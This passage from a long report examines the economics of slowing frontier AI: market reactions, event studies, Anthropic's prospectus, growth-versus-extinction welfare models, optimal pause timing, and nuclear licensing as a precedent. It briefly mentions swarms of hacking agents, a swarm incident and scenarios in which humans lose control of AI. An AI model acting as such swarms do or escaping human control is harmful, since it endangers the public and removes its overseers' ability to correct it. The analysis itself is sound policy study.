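Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation that matches the $5 billion saving in the Larkfield example. Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centres, while Alphabet and Microsoft pay to build them. If progress slowed, Alphabet and Microsoft could stop building and collect the income from the data centres they already own. Luria compared this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged after it cut back on building warehouses when the pandemic ended.

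Other investors seem to have bought shares in companies that AI threatens. Shares in the software firms Autodesk, Intuit and Adobe, which had fallen earlier on fears of AI competition, rose 5 to 8 per cent. The cybersecurity firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained 12 to 14 per cent, which is odd if investors expected a slowdown to make AI less dangerous. They may have been reacting more to Amodei's warning about swarms of hacking agents than to the prospect of a slowdown.

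OpenAI and Anthropic, the two firms at the centre of the story, had no share price because neither had yet listed. The closest substitute was the share price of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, which fell 10.7 per cent in Tokyo according to Choe and 13 per cent according to The News International. But Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI would probably delay listing until 2027, which is bad news for an early investor whether or not AI slows down.

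### What an event study would make of it

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They first choose an estimation window, often 120 to 250 trading days before the event, and measure how the share normally moves with the whole market. This gives two numbers: α, the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β, how many per cent it tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that these numbers don't predict:

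abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 1.8 (both invented). The S&P 500 fell 0.5 per cent, so Nvidia should have fallen 0.9 per cent. It fell 3.4 per cent, so the abnormal return was −2.5 per cent. To judge whether that is unusual, the economist compares it with the standard deviation of Nvidia's abnormal returns. If that is 2 per cent, an abnormal return at least this large, up or down, occurs on about one trading day in five.

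Most studies therefore add up abnormal returns over several days and average them across many firms. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) does this for news about AI agents, from the day before each event to the day after. It leaves out the payments company Fiserv, one of its 32 chosen firms, because the price data lacked a stable enough history. The study shows why a comparison group is useful. Around an event on 24 February 2026, trading roughly doubled both in the service vendors that the news seemed to concern and in the comparison firms.

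A proper event study of 14 September would have to subtract the effects of a lot of other market news. Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel that morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years before closing at 4.98 per cent, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88 per cent. Bond yields affect r, the return investors require. The ten-year yield closed just 0.02 percentage points higher than on Friday, but if Larkfield's r rose by that much, its value under the formula would fall by 1 per cent.

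Averaging across chipmakers wouldn't help much either, because they fell together for the same reasons, so twenty of them provide little more evidence than one. Nvidia is also so large that its fall pulled down the S&P 500, which makes its abnormal return look smaller than it was.

An event study can only measure how prices respond to unexpected news, and some of this news was already public. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word extinction as a risk factor, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. AI shares had also been falling for some time on worries that they were too expensive.

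More importantly, nobody imposed a limit that day. Luria pointed out that the firms had not announced a moratorium on training, and President Trump rejected new guardrails. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a considerable new risk for chip shares but didn't expect a large slowdown, since the leading AI firms had only recently launched big infrastructure projects. If investors saw a one in ten chance of a binding limit, the fall in share prices would reflect only about a tenth of the loss they would expect from one. The day's price moves are reasonable evidence of who would gain or lose from a slowdown, but they don't reliably show how much.

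### Studies of actual restrictions

Italy provided a cleaner test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) compared Italian firms with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent.

This seems too large for a ban that lasted about four weeks. With a 12 per cent discount rate, delaying all future income by a month lowers a firm's value by about 1 per cent. Investors may have feared a longer ban or more rules, or something else may have hurt those firms in April. The study also covers customers who lost a tool rather than AI firms, but it does suggest that a limit on AI firms can be expensive for companies that don't train models themselves.

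*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that firms whose shares are sensitive to AI earn higher returns than other firms, and that the gap is wider around the release of major models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. A rule that delayed releases would presumably delay some of those gains.

Regulation can also favour firms that are good at dealing with it. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Firms with a deep presence in the EU that were rapidly hiring AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for firms with experience complying with earlier rules, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. These firms later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when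 their competitors were less established there.

This is the best evidence for the protection channel, but it compares firms with one another, so it doesn't show whether the proposal made AI firms as a group more or less valuable. It also provides little evidence about the effects of a cap on training, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which EU lawmakers added later.

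Uncertainty about the rules may itself be costly. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily series for four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Shen measured how strongly each American share reacted to surprises in each series. Only misinformation had a reliable link to returns. The shares that rose most with surprises in misinformation coverage earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least responsive ones, or about 6 to 7 per cent a year, after adjusting for standard risks.

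The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the peaks in that series mostly coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen concludes that the series tracks how clear the policy outlook is, and that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when the outlook is unclear. That extra return raises r in the valuation formula. If unclear rules raised Larkfield's r from 12 to 12.5 per cent, its value would fall to $800 billion. A clear and fairly strict treaty could therefore be better for shareholders than years of argument about one.

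Shen's reading is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and depends on how the peaks are interpreted. The malicious-use series, which is closer to the fears behind frontier safety limits, had no reliable effect on returns. There was no usable series for failures of AI systems themselves.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks, and can be sued if the prospectus misleads buyers. Companies therefore word a prospectus more carefully than an essay or a pledge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the first from a company whose main business is building frontier models and whose chief executive was publicly asking for limits on them.

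Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors can therefore accept a costly delay for safety's sake, but they don't have to, because they decide how to strike the balance.

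Ordinary Anthropic shareholders would find it hard to overrule them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. An investor who thought Anthropic was too cautious or too reckless could sell their shares, but could not change its approach by voting.

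Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the Trust would act as a safety body and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but treating the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do together. That is consistent with what a firm stands to lose by slowing down alone, although Amodei's November essay went on to commit the firm to some short delays of its own.

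Mowshowitz also identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A waiting period before new models are allowed to help build their successors would therefore restrict the activity the company says its future depends on. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, in an amendment on 2 November, the company expected that it might "imminently" see AI speed up its progress enough to meet a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the firm's own safety framework, and so trigger extra safety rules.

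The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 take up about 94 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If insurers can't cover the loss, shareholders bear it up to the value of their shares, as in the Larkfield example with a yearly chance of ruin.

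Nolan also describes a different kind of political risk. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the firm refused to allow use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. The prospectus warns that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere because of the dispute. Investors therefore also have to consider that a government may penalise a firm for keeping a safety limit, as happened here.

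The accounts suggest that Anthropic would save less from a slowdown than Alphabet or Microsoft. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has already promised to pay this money, while the companies Luria discusses can stop building. Anthropic might therefore be closer to Larkfield's $667 billion outcome than the $833 billion one.

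Anthropic could cut some of its spending during a delay. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It spent $5.0 billion that quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and it could let the short-term contracts lapse first. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion of cash in hand, so a delay of a few months would be unlikely to threaten the company's survival.

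### The flotation and the share price

None of this deterred buyers. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Two days later, the company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

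Under Larkfield's formula, with a 12 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent growth, a $1.75 trillion firm should produce $35 billion of cash next year. Anthropic produced $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Buyers at that price must expect it to grow much faster than 10 per cent for years, and a long slowdown would threaten that growth. Either they thought a strict limit unlikely or they thought Anthropic would do well under one, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

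Later trading in Anthropic's shares doesn't settle how safety limits affect a firm's value. Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above $83, at around $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). No binding limit on frontier AI was introduced or removed in those two weeks. The agreement of 3 December on dates for outside audits would suit an event study, but Anthropic's shares had by then traded for only ten days, far too few to establish how much their price normally moves in a day.

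## How much progress is it worth giving up for safety?

Share prices show what a limit might cost a firm's owners. But most people who would gain from AI, or suffer in an AI disaster, own no shares in Anthropic or its rivals, and a government deciding on a treaty has to consider the effects on them too.

### Why a firm's interests differ from society's

Suppose an accident with one of Larkfield's models could kill a million people. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which puts the harm at $10 trillion. Larkfield is worth $1 trillion, so its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of that. Now suppose an extra round of tests costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The tests would save the shareholders an expected $10 billion and society an expected $100 billion. They are worth five times their cost to society, but a firm that considered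 only its shareholders would skip them.

Firms also don't receive most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to consumers. AI firms may keep more, but if Larkfield delays a model that helps doctors, it loses only the hospitals' fees, while patients may lose years of life. This is why economists have usually worried that firms innovate too slowly, as Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A frontier AI firm could be both too careless about disasters and too slow to release useful products.

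Competition can lead firms to risk even their own survival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. When more firms share the same resources, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This strengthens the commercial case for a rule that binds every firm.

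### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long humanity should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The AI raises each person's consumption by a rate g every year, and every year carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, people stop using the AI and, if they have survived, live at the level they have reached forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

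expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. In the second, c₀ is consumption today and u is utility, which measures how well off someone is at a given level of consumption. Death counts as zero utility.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ.

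In one of Jones's cases, growth is 10 per cent a year and the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, so the planner stops when v reaches 10. People's consumption at that point depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With γ = 1, doubling someone's income adds the same utility whether they are rich or poor. If today's consumption is set to 1, v equals 6 + ln(c) and reaches 10 when people are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, with a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent risk. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2 per cent.

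The difference is so large because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that infinite wealth could bring, so there is little more to gain from taking the risk. The result is also sensitive to δ, the yearly risk. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the planner never starts the AI for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

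His other model treats AI as a single gamble and lets it improve health. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With γ = 2, welfare is

7/d − 1/(d + g)

where d is the death rate plus 1 per cent for discounting the future. This gives 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI, and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7 with AI that raises growth to 10 per cent. The largest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29 per cent.

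| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than money. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and the planner weighs them directly against the years that extinction would take.

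A planner who cares more about the distant future isn't necessarily more cautious. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't change death rates and rises to 91.2 per cent if it halves them. The 91.2 per cent figure depends on the population growing faster forever because fewer people die. It also depends on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree with this, and those people would accept less risk.

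More importantly for a treaty, the model assumes the gamble is now or never, though Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include pauses. The original code missed some assumptions under which a pause was the best choice, and a correction in August 2025 added them.

### Learning before adopting

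In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that adopts AI one sector at a time and learns as it goes. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster shows that it is, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, so they suffer the damage forever. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

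With equal comparative advantage in every sector, a planner should adopt the technology in a sector only if

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, growing at rates g_N and g_O, and r is the discount rate. μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. h is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which includes the old technology's forgone output and the damage in excess of what the new one produces.

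Every year without a disaster lowers μ. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, so μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. Waiting therefore lowers the right side, while the new technology's lead raises the left. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt first, and the rest follow as confidence grows.

Faster progress can justify slower adoption. Suppose the new technology already produces 10 per cent more than the old one, the damage would be twice its output, and half of all sectors would be stuck with it. With Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4 per cent and old growth rate of 2 per cent, a technology growing at 2.6 per cent is worth adopting once μ falls below about 3.1 per cent. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, adoption is not worthwhile until μ is below 0.7 per cent. Faster growth makes the possible damage much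 larger, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits still to come. In their simulations, full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one.

There is less reason to wait if society can undo its mistakes. When η is zero, the right side is also zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, some delay may still be worthwhile, but faster growth then favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that fast adoption can be best if regulators can prevent misuse in other ways.

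The time spans deserve little weight. The equation only works if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't be used for growth anywhere near Jones's 10 per cent. Firms in the model also keep all of their output as profit but bear only part of the damage, which is why they adopt too fast. If firms capture as little of an innovation's value as Nordhaus found, that would push them to adopt more slowly.

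Their remedies differ from most of the limits proposed for frontier AI. They suggest taxing each sector for the harm its firms ignore, or banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. A compute threshold delays a model for every use, including harmless ones. The paper therefore supports measures such as keeping AI from controlling power grids more strongly than it supports a cap on training, unless the danger comes from the model itself.

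### The case against waiting

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to the growth of a $100 trillion world economy. Starting a year later would leave the world about $1 trillion poorer every year from then on. In poor countries, part of that money would have paid for food and medicine.

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, Bostrom estimates they could expect about 1,400. On those figures, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is more than 40. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would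 be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, a year's wait raises the chance of success to 55 per cent, but about one person in 40 dies during that year. An average person's chance of benefiting still rises from 50 to about 53.6 per cent, so waiting is better. If the risk is only 5 per cent, the same wait lowers that chance from 95 to about 93 per cent. In Bostrom's full calculation, the best wait is 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent, and zero for 5 per cent. If safety research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, he would launch immediately even at 50 per cent.

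This is a serious argument for the old and the sick, who may not survive a long pause. Its weakest assumption is that success brings cures quickly. Bostrom expects medical advances made shortly before AGI to need long trials before they lower death rates, and some of that delay might remain afterwards. He also deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Older people don't all want to hurry, either. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

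Gans disputes the other half of the case for delay, the idea that people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, while Gans assumes that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year and has a 40 per cent chance of also doing harm of 3 a year. Using it for the first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can withdraw the technology, they keep it for a second year only if it is harmless, which adds an expected value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The two-year total is 0.4, so they should adopt it despite the expected loss in the first year. If they can't withdraw it, the total is −0.4, and caution is again the better choice.

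Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* names misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A pause would probably teach us little about these. This argument against a pause is much weaker for the dangers behind the proposed treaties, because nobody should discover by trial and error whether a model can start an epidemic. Testers can look for some dangerous abilities in a laboratory, though not well enough to certify a model as safe. A pause would be wasted if nobody did this testing during it.

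In separate work on the direction of innovation, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. But Larkfield can't pay $10 trillion, so liability alone would not give it enough incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Liability can also reduce innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell 35 per cent after a possible extension of liability.

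Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom warns that work may move to less careful countries, or into the armed forces if a treaty exempts national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. MIRI's proposed ban on some research would reduce the risk of a sudden advance, but enforcing it would require more of the state control that Bostrom also fears. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the world would never get the benefits of AI.

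### When should a pause happen?

Bostrom would generally move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. Gan reaches a different answer using a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026).

Gan considers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of humans losing control, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk from each of three companies below about 1.6 per cent without delaying any stage by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

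The solution is to pause capabilities research for the first 12 months and put all the firm's computing power into safety research. The firm then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capabilities research that would have needed half the total needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, no policy can keep both promises.

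Customers lose only 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, because most of that value comes late, but they get no service for the first 30 months. Larkfield would have no income from customers during that period, so somebody would have to finance it.

An early pause is best in this scenario because safety research protects every later model and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause that begins very late can raise the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous during the pause. Gan also tested Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. Tripling the research's productivity by the end of the period did not change the best start date. The best start moved to about the ninth month only when half of the early knowledge also went out of date, and the benefit over pausing at once was about three percentage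 points.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a powerful AI is dangerous before its release. In Bostrom's basic model, the catastrophe comes at launch, so people can study an unreleased AGI without adding to that risk. Gan counts danger for every month that a capable AI operates. The swarm incident that alarmed Amodei makes Gan's assumption look more realistic, but Gan's numbers are judgments. Gan's model also assumes that firms obey and that rivals affect only the deadline.

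*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year on AI safety, if the spending reduced the risk effectively. In most of the cases Jones examined, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile even without counting future generations.

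Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*, finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might choose not to develop AI that surpasses humans at all economically valuable work if the risk could not be eliminated. As in Jones's table, this result reverses only if utility has no upper limit. The case for spending more on safety is stronger than the case for any particular delay, because spending on safety research doesn't directly keep a useful medicine from anyone who is ill today.

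### What the answer depends on

| Quantity | Values in the research | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% in Gan's scenario; 25% by 2100 from one group of forecasters; medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers | Judgments, about different events and periods |
| Productivity of safety research | Bostrom tries risk reductions from zero to 99% a year | Nobody has measured it |
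| Extra growth from AI | 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year in a forecast that Acemoglu and Lensman cite; 8 in Jones's example | Forecasts and assumptions |
| Health benefits | None, a halved death rate, or lives of 1,400 years | Assumptions |
| Curvature of utility | Jones tries 1 to 3 | Economists mostly prefer values above 1 |
| Chance that harm is irreversible | Half in Acemoglu and Lensman's example; zero or certain in Gans's model | Assumptions, and it surely differs between harms |

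For someone who accepts the researchers' median risk estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, the health benefits may decide whether AI is worth building. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, that risk is above Jones's cutoff of 4.9 per cent if AI only makes people richer, but far below the cutoff of 29 per cent if it also halves death rates. Even if building AI is better than never building it, waiting a year may be better still, depending on how productive safety research is.

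Governments could learn more about how productive safety research is by funding it and tracking its results. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who knew that the research was as productive as assumed could shorten the initial pause from 12 months to seven and a half. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent of five years' services instead of 13 per cent.

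## What do nuclear power and aviation show about licensing dangerous technology?

Nobody can yet say how much a given limit on AI would improve safety. Nuclear power and aviation offer a longer record, because governments have licensed both for generations and signed treaties about them. Those treaties leave most decisions about individual firms to national regulators, but the nuclear treaties divide the work quite differently from the aviation ones.

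### What the nuclear treaties cover

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders and others proposed an "IAEA for AI", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's job is narrower than the phrase suggests. Its compulsory inspections, called safeguards, check that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. Inspectors can enter privately owned plants, as chemical weapons inspectors can.

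Much of the work is bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 45 and has 104 at the end, 1 kilogram is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. At a factory that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors there also rely on seals, cameras and visits at short notice.

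The IAEA can't fine a company or close a plant. If its board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France don't have to accept safeguards, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states, though each has volunteered some civilian plants. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

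The Convention on Nuclear Safety, rather than the safeguards system, covers the risk of a reactor meltdown. States adopted it in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Each party must have a regulator, keep it separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and ban anyone from running a nuclear power station without a licence. The parties report on their own performance and question each other at meetings every three years. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and it places the main responsibility for safety on the licence holder. The limits that bind a reactor company therefore come almost entirely from national law.

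### Licensing one reactor design

The US regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the Part 50 rules, which date from 1956, a company first applies for a permit to build a reactor and later for a licence to run it. The weakness is that the company spends most of its money before it knows whether it may run the reactor.

Part 52, which dates from 1989, moves the decisions earlier in the process. The NRC can certify a reactor design for use anywhere in the country. A utility then applies for a combined licence to build and run that design at a particular site. At that stage, the NRC looks mainly at local matters such as earthquakes. Before loading fuel, the utility must show that it has built what the NRC approved.

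The American company NuScale took its small reactor through the first of these stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NuScale applies for certification of its design |
| March 2017 | The NRC accepts the application for review |
| August 2020 | NRC staff finish the safety review |
| January 2023 | The NRC certifies the design |
| November 2023 | The first customers, a group of utilities in Utah, cancel their plant after its expected cost rises |
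| May 2025 | The NRC approves a later, more powerful version |

NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The application was 12,000 pages long, with another two million pages available to the NRC's auditors. NuScale would have needed much of this engineering anyway, so only part of the $500 million is a cost of regulation. The public also paid a share, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million of federal funding for small reactors since 2014.

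NuScale caused some of the delay itself. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) explains that the company applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. Tests during the review led to changes in the valves. Reviewers also worried that emergency cooling could redistribute boron, which absorbs neutrons, and so let the chain reaction restart. NuScale changed the design in response to this and several other problems, so the review was more than paperwork.

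The wait after August 2020 is harder to defend. The engineers had already approved the design, but the NRC took 29 months to turn their approval into a formal rule. According to Fortune (2023), the design was only the seventh that the United States had cleared.

### How much of the cost comes from regulation?

American reactors became more expensive as the industry built more of them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) measures this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Forecasters usually assume a rate of 1 to 10 per cent for nuclear power. For 107 American plants, the paper estimates a rate of −115 per cent, which means that cost multiplied by 2.15 with each doubling. Repeating a design didn't lower costs either, as the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four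 most common designs.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made American reactors even slower and more expensive to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, emphasizes rules that changed during construction above other causes. The number of official guides to acceptable design and building practice rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

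These figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in a single night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object to this and accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively. Leaving out interest matters because interest adds more to the cost when construction takes longer. If a company borrows at 8 per cent and spends evenly over five years, interest adds about 23 per cent to the overnight cost. Over eleven years it adds 60 per cent. A plant with 2.8 times the overnight cost and 2.2 times the building time would therefore cost about 3.7 times as much, including interest.

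In South Korea, by contrast, overnight costs halved between reactors begun in 1972 and those begun in 1997, though later ones cost slightly more. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that a single Korean company designs, builds, owns and runs the plants. Korean reactors need licences too, so licensing alone can't explain the American rise. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently checked cost data from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing, so the Korean figures should be treated with some caution.

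None of this isolates how much of the cost increase regulation caused. Eash-Gates and colleagues come closest. They found that 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of a whole plant from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules pushed these costs up, but so did poor management. In one survey from the period, workers blamed 27 per cent of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

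The other figure concerns the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. About 30 per cent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came from safety staff and inspections that slowed work on site. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so the 30 per cent can't be applied to the whole plant. It also leaves out costs from safety rules that changed the design. The steel shell was five times as thick in 2017 as in 1987, partly because a new cooling system that needs less human help in an emergency required a separate shell.

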